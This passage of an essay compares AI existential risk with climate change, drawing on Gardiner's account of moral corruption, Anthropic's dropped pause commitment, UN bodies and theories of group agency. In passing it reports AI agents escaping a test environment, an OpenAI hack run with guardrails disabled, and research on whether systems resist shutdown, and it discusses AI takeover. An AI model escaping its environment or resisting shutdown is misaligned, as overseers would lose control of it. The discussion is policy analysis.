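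Small accidents are likely, but they are unlikely to lead to a ban. Very large ones would be more persuasive, but they are less likely and might leave no survivors to persuade. Cappelen and colleagues think two further conditions matter: AI must clearly have caused the accident, and it must not look as if a simple adjustment would prevent another. The OpenAI incident met the first condition but arguably not the second. *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls the reply that the hack took place in a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off, so people could easily conclude that developers need only leave them on.

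Past technologies that caused harm have met different responses. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. No American company has built a nuclear power plant from scratch since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which injured nobody, although the existing Vogtle plant in Georgia has gained two reactors and orders for new reactors had already collapsed before the accident. Yet air pollution kills about seven million people a year and road accidents more than a million, and governments have banned neither polluting machines nor cars. People seem to react more strongly to a sudden accident with an obvious cause than to a steady loss of life. If so, governments would learn very little from the accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh describes.

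People have learned less from climate disasters than campaigners hoped. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the floods in Pakistan in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026, none of which has led to change in proportion to the problem. It explains this using the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones. AI policy has plenty of ideas but no broad movement yet. On this view, campaigners should build a movement before the next accident, because public attention soon moves on.

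Faster progress could also mean fewer warnings. Suppose that for some period AI can cause a serious accident but not an irrecoverable one, and that such an accident has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one warning is 65 per cent if the period lasts ten years, but 19 per cent if it lasts two. Rapid deployment might offset this by causing more accidents per year, but governments would still have less time to respond to each.

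Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, raise the possibility that safety measures make the first disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she would still fall, but from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI. Suppose that a failure that kills at least 10,000 people is certain to happen eventually, that it will be worse if AI is more powerful when it happens, and that safety measures postpone it until AI is more powerful. Safety measures would then do more harm than good.

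One objection is that people learn from failure. A climber who breaks an ankle may change her methods, while one who is only bruised may not, so a worse first fall could prevent a fatal one later. The paper replies that the original argument applies again to every later climb, and that AI may have advanced before people and organisations can apply each lesson. It presents the argument as a puzzle to solve, not as a policy.

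Letting AI fail early is useful only if people learn from the failure, which is doubtful according to the paper itself. In the climbing analogy, refusing the chalk helps only if the low fall stops the climber or makes her more careful. If she finds chalk elsewhere and climbs to the same height, the refusal has only added a fall. The argument also assumes that failure is certain. If safety measures give developers a reasonable chance of avoiding disaster altogether, they are worth having even if they would make a failure worse.

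### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations has begun to build institutions for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, created in 1988. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the panel's findings. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over American objections, and the Dialogue has since met for the first time. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that the loudest applause there went to a call to action about AI's effects on children, not to warnings about biological weapons.

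Under the Assembly's resolution, the panel reviews existing research and publishes a summary every year. It covers only non-military uses of AI and may not prescribe policies. The IPCC, which also avoids prescribing policies, has usually taken five to eight years over each major assessment, so the new panel is faster. A yearly report may still be too slow, because on Raschka's figures the best open-weight model trails the best closed one by about three months. Open-weight models could therefore match the closed models covered in the panel's latest report well before the next report appears.

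Access is probably a bigger problem than timing. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide for themselves, but METR needed a company's permission to study its unreleased models. A panel that relied on published research about released models would probably have missed the acceleration at Anthropic.

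## Gaps in ethical theory and self-serving reasoning about AI

A scientific panel, however quickly it reported, could not tell governments how much to give up for a small chance of preventing human extinction. That is a question for ethical theory, which is not ready to answer it. Gardiner calls this unreadiness the theoretical storm. He worries most that people who would rather not act can use an unsolved problem as an excuse.

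The main gaps in ethical theory for AI concern probabilities that nobody can check, people who will never exist if humanity dies out, and the moral standing of AI systems.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. Vold and Harris noted that nobody can check the probability of an AI catastrophe against experience. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that people can only judge how plausible forecasts of catastrophe are. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points.

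This is right about the final catastrophe but too pessimistic about the steps that might lead to it. Researchers can test whether a system resists shutdown, and the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in July 2026 provided further evidence. The review covers papers found in September 2024, so it misses most of this evidence. But even good evidence about the steps does not give a probability for the catastrophe.

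Climate risk is easier to assess than AI risk. Climate scientists have thermometers, satellites and ice cores, as Chatonsky points out, and can check their forecasts of warming against measurements. The hardest remaining questions about climate are how much damage the warming will do and how much weight to give damage in the distant future. Informed people still disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is likely at all.

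Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies, would put the burden of proof on those who say everything is fine. That is sensible when precautions require little sacrifice. But it doesn't help us decide how much to sacrifice for them, and someone could demand the same proof about any disaster they can imagine.

### People who would never exist

Most of the damage from climate change will fall on future generations, who will exist whatever governments do. Policy affects which people are born, because it changes where people live and work and therefore who has children together. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that this makes it hard to say a policy has wronged people who would not have existed without it. But there will still be people who suffer the floods, whereas nobody would be alive after human extinction.

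Gardiner designed his main example so that utilitarians and their critics could both condemn it. In the example, each group gains a little and burdens later groups a lot. If there are no later groups, utilitarians and their critics no longer agree.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, count the loss of future people as immense. They suppose that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century, which gives an expected 100 trillion future people. Rival "person-affecting" views hold that it matters that people's lives go well, but not that more people come into existence. Someone who holds such a view might not think extinction is so bad, apart from the deaths of those alive at the time.

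The table shows how much depends on this choice. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent. The middle row applies the same assumption to the eight billion people alive today, assuming the catastrophe would kill them all.

| Use of £10,000 | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| AI grants, counting everyone who might ever live | 10,000 |
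| AI grants, counting only people alive today | 0.8 |
| The best charities that help people now | About 4 |

The grants are either 2,500 times better than the best ordinary charity or five times worse, depending on an unsettled question in ethics. But if the money reduced the risk ten times as much, the middle figure would rise to 8, and both views would favour the grants. The ethical question matters most when the risk is small or expensive to reduce. If Christiano is right about the next three years, people can justify a great deal of caution without appealing to the interests of people not yet born.

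Greaves and colleagues also argue that someone with a person-affecting view should still worry about the distant future. AI systems with bad values might gain lasting influence over a world that still has people, much as a warmer climate could leave later societies permanently poorer.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that this puzzle arises only because philosophers try to add up wellbeing from no particular point of view, without regard to history or justice, and that they should dissolve such puzzles instead of solving them. Her criticism of the method may be right, but a government that has to choose between launching superintelligence in 9 years and in 38 will still give future people some weight, possibly zero.

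### Whether AI systems count

In *Climate Change and Moral Corruption*, a commentary on Gardiner's 2011 book, Di Paola (2013) notes that philosophers have had some success arguing that animals have moral standing, but much less arguing the same for plants, species and landscapes.

If some AI systems can suffer, people might wrong them by confining, altering or deleting them. The same systems might also be dangerous, and developers already use AI in safety research, so one system could be a possible victim, a possible threat and an adviser on safety at once. A coral reef can also be a victim of climate policy, but it doesn't threaten people or help write the policy.

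Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. Even so, Bareis and colleagues found papers that define an intelligent machine as a sentient one, or treat the arrival of self-conscious AI as the start of a new era. This confuses whether a machine can suffer with whether it could take control, and either could be true without the other.

Mistakes about whether an AI system can suffer could be very serious in either direction. People who wrongly believe it can may hesitate to shut it down in an emergency. People who wrongly believe it cannot may do enormous harm, because a company can run millions of copies. Whether AI systems can feel also affects how bad human extinction would be. If every additional good life makes the world better, a future full of contented machines might make up for the loss of humanity. Most people would find that conclusion appalling, which is a reason to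 doubt the premise.

Gardiner holds that people can recognise clear cases of wrongdoing, and build on points where existing theories agree, without waiting for better theories. One such point is that it is wrong to expose billions of people to a serious risk of death, without their agreement, for a modest gain. People can accept this without taking a view about the unborn or about machines. But developers deny that the gain would be modest, and some also deny that the risk is serious. They know the technology best, and they also stand to make a fortune if they are right.

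### Eight ways to reason badly

Gardiner illustrates moral corruption with John Dashwood in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. Dashwood promises his dying father that he will look after his stepmother and half-sisters, and plans to give the sisters £3,000. His wife argues that this would rob their own son and that half-sisters are hardly relations. The sum shrinks as they talk, until he concludes that he need only help the women move house and send them some fish and game now and then. He accepts one weak argument after another because he likes their conclusions, without ever deciding to break his promise.

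In the 2006 article, Gardiner names eight forms that such corruption can take, but does not define them. The examples below are invented.

| Form | How it might appear in arguments about AI |
|---|---|
| Distraction | A company answers questions about safety by announcing a medical breakthrough |
| Complacency | A minister assumes that safeguards are adequate because nothing terrible has happened yet |
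| Unreasonable doubt | An investor demands proof of a catastrophe before accepting any precaution |
| Selective attention | A lobbyist quotes an expert's forecast of new cures but leaves out the same expert's estimate of the risk |
| Delusion | Engineers convince themselves that their own system could never deceive them |
| Pandering | A politician promises voters the fastest possible progress at no risk |
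| False witness | A company tells a regulator that a model passed a test it failed |
| Hypocrisy | A chief executive calls for restraint while secretly speeding up |

Complacency here needs no machine to encourage it, unlike the moral complacency that concerns Kaas.

Gardiner explains only selective attention at length. A politician who wants to delay can dwell on scientific uncertainty, stress economic calculations that heavily discount future damage, or warn that action would threaten people's way of life. These points are all relevant, but the politician misleads by saying little about the scientific consensus or what people alive today are doing to future generations, both of which would make the duty to act harder to avoid.

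### What talk of a race leaves out

Gardiner makes the same charge against the view of climate politics as a contest between nations, which assumes that each state represents its future citizens. On that assumption, self-interest should be enough to solve the problem, and countries that fail will harm only themselves.

He gives an example from a survey of game theory and climate diplomacy by Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad. They claimed to cover every relevant game with two players and two choices, but they assumed that countries gain no economic advantage when they all pollute. That assumption rules out from the start the possibility that everyone alive profits at the expense of later generations.

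Talk of an AI race between the United States and China can hide similar conflicts. It treats each country as a single player with a single payoff, although shareholders of an American AI company stand to gain far more than most Americans while everyone shares the danger. It also encourages people to focus only on what China will do. An American government could require better protection against theft, or spend far more on safety research, without first knowing what China will do. Anthropic (2026) itself observed in February that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, while discussion of safety had made little progress in the federal government.

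The comparison has limits, because the rivalry is real and an AI takeover could kill the people now in charge. Katzke and Futerman also start from the idea of a race, yet argue for cooperation. Leaving something out of a model does not by itself make the reasoning corrupt. The suspicion of self-serving reasoning is stronger when someone cites the race as a reason to develop AI faster but shows no interest in ending it.

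### Anthropic's pause commitment

The most disputed example of a developer changing its mind is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

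The third version, of 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces public, non-binding safety goals and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review of the reports in some circumstances. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

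Anthropic gave three reasons for the February change:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
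- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The company said it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Semafor reports a blunter explanation from one executive, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

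Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, saying both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

Other developers have abandoned promises too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The index gave failing grades for safety to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the grading penalised open models and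 that it was also risky to let a few companies decide privately what is safe for everyone.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, and that the share sale still raised over $81 billion.

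### The lesser evil

Behind the executive's remark is an argument that careful developers often make. If they stopped, less careful ones would lead. Gardiner criticised an argument of much the same form in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had reopened the debate about putting sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Supporters of research on the idea reasoned roughly as follows:

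1. Cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but governments have made little progress and probably won't make much soon.
2. In perhaps fifty years, people may therefore have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad.
4. It will be an option only if serious research starts now.
5. Research should therefore start now.

For AI, the argument is that it would be best if all developers held back, but they are not doing so, and somebody will therefore build superintelligence. On this reasoning, a careful builder is less bad than a careless one, and a careful company can build it first only if it keeps up with its competitors now.

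Gardiner objects that preparing for a climate emergency may help to bring it about, because governments that expect a technical remedy may make even less effort to cut emissions. The danger is greater with AI, because a careful company also intensifies the race. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious circle in which weaker safety commitments speed up development, and faster development creates pressure to weaken them further.

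Suppose a reckless lab is leading the AI race and has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A careful lab, which would have a 10 per cent chance if it won, could join the race with an even chance of winning. If nothing else changes, joining cuts the overall risk to 15 per cent, the average of 10 and 20. But if the extra competition makes both labs hurry, adding 5 percentage points to the risk from whichever wins, the overall risk stays at 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a real careful lab would have to estimate its own, and it would have a strong financial interest in the answer.

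Gardiner also objects that the argument ignores other options. He imagines a family that expects climate change to cause chaos and so takes its children out of school to train them for combat. Fighting may be less bad than starving, but the family has given up on preventing the chaos. People worried about climate catastrophe could instead develop cheap clean energy or stockpile solar panels for an emergency. Researchers worried about AI could design ways of detecting secret training runs, or campaign for laws.

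Anthropic has a reasonable answer to this. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and that such policies influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company with no frontier models would probably have had less influence. This is a reason to stay near the frontier of AI development, though not necessarily to try to be first.

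Gardiner's last objection concerns responsibility. Someone who puts other people in danger owes them more than a bad way to escape it, and may have to compensate them or take on extra risk. Every leading AI developer can say that its rivals created the danger, but together they have created the emergency that each cites.

Gardiner accepts that someone who sees a child drowning should not stop to ask how the child got into the water. The choice about geoengineering was decades away when he wrote, whereas AI developers already have rivals a few months behind them. In *Picking Our Poison*, Freiman (2022) replies that people who really are forced to choose should choose the lesser evil. Gardiner's objections are therefore stronger against starting another frontier company than against staying in a race that nobody can stop alone.

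### The charges against those who warn

Critics make similar accusations against people who warn about AI catastrophe. Crary criticises longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a leading moral priority. She argues that it draws attention away from present suffering and leaves the economic system that causes much of it unexamined, which helps explain why rich donors like it. She notes that a charitable fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation closely linked to longtermism, before FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

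Some longtermists rank AI above climate change because they think AI is more likely to kill everyone. Crary replies that climate change is already killing and uprooting large numbers of people, many of them from groups that have long suffered injustice. She suspects that AI seems more urgent to longtermists partly because they think they can deal with it using the tools they already have, without great social change. If so, worrying about AI could be a way to avoid thinking about climate change.

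In a related criticism, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on harm from existing models, which criminals have used for fraud and data theft.

Crary's argument is strong against anyone who uses trillions of possible people to make present deaths look trivial. It is much weaker against a warning like Christiano's, which concerns people alive today. To show that such warnings divert attention from present harms, a critic would need evidence that the money or political effort would otherwise have gone to those harms rather than to something else entirely. Gardiner also warns of the opposite danger, that concern for today's poor can be a cover for ignoring later generations.

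The charge of regulatory capture is that companies ask for rules that will keep out competitors. David Sacks made this charge against Amodei's plan for a law on frontier AI, and *The MisAnthropic Statement* also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The mechanism is plausible, because if complying with a law cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, while a small competitor might have to close.

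A law that suits the largest companies may still protect the public, as licences for nuclear power stations do. It is more useful to ask which parts of a proposal would burden its author. In Amodei's plan, the power to block risky training and the wait between models would restrict a leading company most. Broad paperwork requirements for small developers whose models pose little danger would be better evidence of regulatory capture.

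### Who can be corrupted

Di Paola complains that Gardiner is vague about who "we" are when he says we are vulnerable to moral corruption. Sometimes he seems to mean affluent people alive today, and at other times governments or all of humanity. Di Paola thinks the difference matters because businesses owe their first duty to living shareholders and governments to living citizens, so it is not clear that they do wrong by thinking short-term. Individuals have less excuse because they are morally expected to be impartial, and Di Paola concludes that they are the ones open to corruption.

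Gardiner answers that a first duty to shareholders does not cancel a company's duties to everyone else. This duty is an even weaker excuse with AI, because an AI takeover could kill the shareholders too.

Gardiner also says he is mainly concerned with the damage to public debate, not the guilt of particular people. He worries less about those who offer a bad argument than about those who accept it, usually governments and the public. On this view, whether Amodei sincerely believes that Anthropic must stay in the race matters less than whether Congress should believe it.

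Di Paola also asks whether corruption affects people's understanding or their character. Dashwood knows his duty and argues himself out of it. But if ethical theory is as weak as Gardiner says, people may have no clear duty to argue themselves out of, and their failure to act looks more like weakness of will. Di Paola's remedy is for individuals to make a "resolve", an intention they keep despite temptation, awkward new information and what other people do.

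Anthropic's original commitment was rather like a resolve, though made by a company instead of a person. When the company gave it up, a board member wrote that the new approach avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who was tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Di Paola might call giving up the commitment weakness of will. Gardiner thinks resolves are too rigid because a person of good character responds to new reasons, so he would have to ask whether Anthropic's reasons were good.

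### Telling corruption from honest disagreement

Gardiner describes a form of bad reasoning that he calls "creative myopia", and it suggests a test. Someone who reasons this way gives a strong moral reason for an action, but the reason supports that action only because they have already ruled out better ones, from motives that the reason itself condemns. To look for it, one can ask three questions:

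1. What reason does the speaker give?
2. Which other available action would that reason support more strongly?
3. Has the speaker rejected that action because it would not work, or because it would be costly to them?

Honest people can disagree about whether an alternative would work, but it is suspicious when a speaker never considers it or keeps finding new objections after others answer the old ones.

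Not all of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment do well on this test. The company says it may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, but its original policy required a pause in exactly that situation. Ambiguous thresholds are not a much better reason, since a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could pause until it knows more. Only the argument about competitors really supports giving up the commitment.

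That argument would support some alternatives more strongly, such as promising to pause if rivals did the same and working for laws that bind everyone. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Amodei has since proposed binding rules. The new policy also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. These are signs of honest disagreement. But Anthropic's huge spending commitments also give it a strong financial reason to reach the same conclusion. If its rivals verifiably agreed to stop and Anthropic then found some other reason to carry on, its critics would have been right.

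*The MisAnthropic Statement* raises the opposite doubt because it singles out Anthropic. If its reason is the danger of racing to build self-improving AI, that reason applies to every company in the race, and perhaps most of all to those whose safety the Future of Life Institute graded as failing. The organisers answer that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company, and that it was about to sell shares on the strength of that reputation. This is a good reason for a separate statement. The Center for AI Safety had also pursued the broader approach that its own reason supports. It helped to draft a California bill that would have required safety tests from other developers too, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

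Some of the signatories are harder to judge. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, also signed. They may sincerely object to the way Anthropic markets itself. But anyone who signs a warning about a reckless race should be willing to have it applied to their own company or cause.

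## What the comparison shows about humanity as a single agent

Writers on climate change and AI often say that humanity must choose, as though it were one person with a decision to make. This language may suit AI better than climate change because, as Gardiner argues, states could unite, whereas generations can at best act as if they had. Thirteen American states, for example, formed a single government in the 1780s. By contrast, the masons who finished a medieval cathedral could follow the plans of those who began it, but the two groups could never meet to change them.

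If the decisive choices about AI are made in the next few years, everyone who makes them will be alive at the same time and could help set up a body with power over them all. In this respect AI is an easier problem than climate change, unless people lose control of it gradually over several generations.

But unity could also help a selfish generation launch superintelligence early, which suits the people alive at the time in Bostrom's model. And even if agents could in principle unite by 2050, that would be too late to prevent a catastrophe in 2029.

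### A test for group agency

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out a widely used standard from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, under which an agent needs beliefs, desires or preferences, and a capacity to act on them. List and Pettit think companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can all qualify. Their members need not agree about everything. A company's board can adopt a plan by majority vote, and its staff will carry it out even if some of them think it foolish.

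Pettit (2023) also counts an authorised voice and a capacity for commitment among the elements of group agency. A company owes the rent when the right officer signs a lease, but no one is authorised to make commitments on behalf of humanity.

By this standard, humanity does poorly on AI. Nearly everyone wants to survive, which is a shared aim of a sort, but beliefs about the danger differ enormously. The means of acting are also weak, because the agreements of 2026 are voluntary or unwritten. Humanity does better on climate change, mainly because the IPCC has given governments a common account of the facts, but there is still no way to enforce a decision.

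*Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* reports two other tests with a similar result. Peter French's test requires a "corporate decision structure", and Margaret Gilbert's requires members who are jointly ready to act. The world's population seems unlikely to have either.

### Ord on humanity's interests and character

In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, the philosopher Toby Ord grants that humanity is not a coherent agent. People disagree deeply, compete constantly and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he argues that this is true of every collective, and people still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. The purpose is to ask what people could achieve together and what responsibilities they share.

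The reply shows that disagreement alone does not rule out group agency. But a company, unlike humanity, has a way of settling disagreements and acting on the result. For most purposes, Ord doesn't need humanity to be an agent, because a group can have interests without agency. The people in a burning theatre have a common interest in leaving calmly, even if they are strangers and nobody is in charge.

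Ord also compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years and humanity is about 200,000 years old, which would make it 16 in a human life of 80 years. Like many 16-year-olds, it is gaining strength quickly and neglects the long-term harm its actions can do. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes virtues and vices of humanity as a whole, such as patience and imprudence, and allows that such descriptions may only be a useful way to diagnose its weaknesses.

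Comparing humanity to a reckless teenager can mislead as a diagnosis. A reckless teenager needs better judgement, but in the earlier example of ten countries, every government reasons correctly about its own interests and all ten still refuse to cut emissions. Calling this immature suggests that they need to grow up, when they need a fine for refusing. The comparison works better for dangers that people bring on themselves through carelessness, such as when a developer skips a safety test it would have been better off running.

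### Sandberg on a civilisation that might become autonomous

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, goes further than Ord and argues that humanity already shows collective agency. Sandberg defines a civilisation as a cohesive social structure, highly coordinated across time and space, that changes its environment in an organised way and for lasting reasons. The argument then has four main steps:

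1. Civilisations have characters. The Vikings settled new lands opportunistically, Greek cities planned their colonies, and the Chinese empire grew mainly by absorbing and governing its neighbours. A global civilisation could also have a character, and a different one from the one it has.
2. Their behaviour is neither fixed nor random. A few people's ideas can change the whole world, as they did at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Institutions then give those changes a lasting structure.
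3. Institutions let a civilisation learn and respond. Scientists noticed environmental dangers, campaigners publicised them, and governments answered with laws and treaties.
4. A civilisation could become autonomous, which means controlling its actions through rational reflection and its own choices. Sandberg calls humanity's present capacity for this "questionable", because it consists of states with little authority above them, but thinks that the capacity is growing.

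The argument depends largely on how a civilisation is defined. If a civilisation is by definition highly coordinated, then a global civilisation will have some of what agency requires. Sandberg accepts that people may dispute whether a global civilisation exists now, and adds that one may come into existence later.

Sandberg's examples of worldwide coordination include the Montreal Protocol and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They show that states can share an aim and act on it for particular problems, but not that they have a standing ability to do so. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the nuclear treaty. Judging humanity only by its treaties also overlooks the many problems on which states reached no agreement.

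Good results are not enough for collective virtue. Sandberg discusses markets, which may make everyone richer although nobody is aiming at general prosperity. On most of the accounts Sandberg considers, a market is not virtuous, because its members have not committed to the good result. By the same reasoning, if a shortage of chips slowed the AI race, humanity would have been lucky rather than prudent.

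Sandberg suggests that AI could supply the missing coordination, and that humanity may be unable to become autonomous without AI. For example, AI systems might help governments find terms that suit them all and check that each is complying. But Sandberg has aligned AI in mind, and names the loss of human autonomy as one of the main threats from AI. If humanity needs powerful AI to decide things together, it can't decide together whether to build powerful AI. Weaker systems could avoid this problem if they were good enough at helping governments reach agreement before stronger ones arrived.

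Even complete unity would not guarantee a good decision. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Sandberg points out that a singleton might be very good at reducing risk and still be profoundly unvirtuous. Such a singleton would easily pass List and Pettit's test, and so would a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent.

### A Kantian way of acting as if

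Vereb (2022), in *Sustaining the Individual in the Collective*, finds a less demanding idea in Immanuel Kant's writings on history. Kant thought people could fully develop their capacities only as a species, over many generations, because each life is too short. Vereb therefore treats humanity as a "macro agent" that extends across nations and centuries and has duties to itself. The people alive at any time must carry out those duties on its behalf.

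This macro agent is "regulative", Kant's term for an idea that guides thought and action without describing anything known to exist. A historian who looks for progress in history uses a regulative idea, and so does a government that asks what humanity would want from it. Vereb's concept of humanity offers separate generations a way to act as if they were a single agent, and is not meant to meet the test for group agency.

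Unlike some appeals to the greater good, the idea also protects individuals. They keep their own worth, and strict duties to them take priority over conflicting duties to the species. Vereb, for example, holds that a geoengineering scheme is acceptable only if it takes proper account of future people and people in poorer countries. A Kantian could apply the same test to a plan to launch superintelligence, and a plan that risked billions of people's lives without their consent would probably fail it.

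Kant expected people to learn from war that they need peace, and Vereb hopes they will learn from climate change to cooperate. It is harder to expect similar learning from an AI disaster, because it requires survivors who still control their institutions, and an AI takeover would leave no such survivors.

### Whose aims count as humanity's

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that talk of humanity as a whole can present the values of a few people as everyone's. Cremer and Kemp criticise a "techno-utopian approach" that they think dominates research on existential risk. This approach holds that people should explore becoming more than human, that the best future contains the most total wellbeing, and that protecting this future can outweigh present needs. Under one early definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would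 be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction. Few people would say that this definition reflects humanity's interests.

Ord writes that if "we steer humanity to a place of safety", there will be time to think about what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. They note that Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet recommends research into aligned AGI instead of a moratorium or surveys of what citizens want. This may seem prudent to someone who thinks humanity's potential depends on advanced technology, but others may wonder why anybody should build AGI at all.

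Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these values are unusual is suggestive but thin. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey covered only one association, almost twenty years ago, and doesn't show what most people want instead. Cremer and Kemp call for more research on that, and accept that an unpopular view may still be correct.

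They also concede that most people would agree on avoiding extinction. That may be enough for some purposes, but AI policy soon requires agreement on more than survival. In Bostrom's model, the old would launch superintelligence much sooner than the young, though both want to survive. A politician who says "humanity" wants either date is therefore siding with one age group over the other.

A company can have a policy that half its staff dislike, because the staff accept the procedure that produced it. Humanity has no such procedure for AI. Cremer and Kemp want deliberative democratic processes to provide one, which would also make humanity more like an agent.

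### Gardiner's constitutional convention

The global convention that Gardiner proposes would be a procedure of this kind. *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014) asks "morally serious actors" to begin by calling for a convention. Gardiner compares it to the one that drafted the United States constitution in Philadelphia in 1787. It would be a temporary body, representing people everywhere, that recommended new institutions or changes to existing ones. His 2022 essay highlights four guidelines:

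- Comprehensiveness. The convention should consider a very broad range of global, intergenerational issues, and do so at a foundational level.
- Standing authority. It should aim mainly at permanent institutions, with only occasional temporary bodies for single issues.
- Generational representation. People expected to live in different periods should have their own representatives.
- Indefinite time horizon. This representation should reach at least centuries ahead, and probably millennia.

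Two further guidelines require that the convention and other major institutions hold each other to account, and that the convention's design be highly likely to produce adequate recommendations. A later chapter, *Guidelines for a Global Constitutional Convention for Future Generations* (2024), lists ten guidelines.

Gardiner argues that more modest reforms would also need something similar, because if every country created a parliamentary chamber for future generations, somebody would still have to coordinate the chambers. Today's institutions are much weaker. A report by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes commissioners, ombudspersons and research bodies that advise and oversee. These bodies can influence what governments want and believe, but they give humanity no means of acting.

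Gardiner responds to the fear of world government by saying that the convention need not recommend one and could keep existing states as a check on any new institution. His answer to the charge that the convention would be undemocratic is that the present system already ignores many people's concern for later generations. Both answers are reasonable, though they leave the hardest decisions to the convention.

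Anja Karnein worries that an institution with such an open-ended task might lose focus, or let living people pass off their own opinions as the interests of future people. She adds that the living can make themselves heard only in the present. Gardiner replies that every institution runs similar risks, and that the living can always overturn one that treats them unfairly. But if they can overturn it whenever it asks too much of them, it won't restrain them for long. The living would also have to choose who represents future people.

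A convention could help with AI in time if it moved as quickly as the one in Philadelphia. Gardiner notes that the delegates there finished within months. They met in May 1787, and the new government was at work by the spring of 1789. At that pace, a convention that opened in January 2027 would lead to working institutions by the end of 2028, within the three years of Christiano's warning.

The precedent is less encouraging in its details. The thirteen states already shared a congress and had recently fought a war on the same side. The delegates set aside the rule that every state had to approve a change, and let the constitution take effect once nine states had ratified it, though only among those that had. Rhode Island sent no delegates and joined only in 1790. An AI agreement that left out the United States or China for three years might be useless. The delegates also won support by protecting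 slavery, so the "people" in whose name they wrote excluded many whom the constitution would govern, the kind of exclusion Cremer and Kemp would fear.

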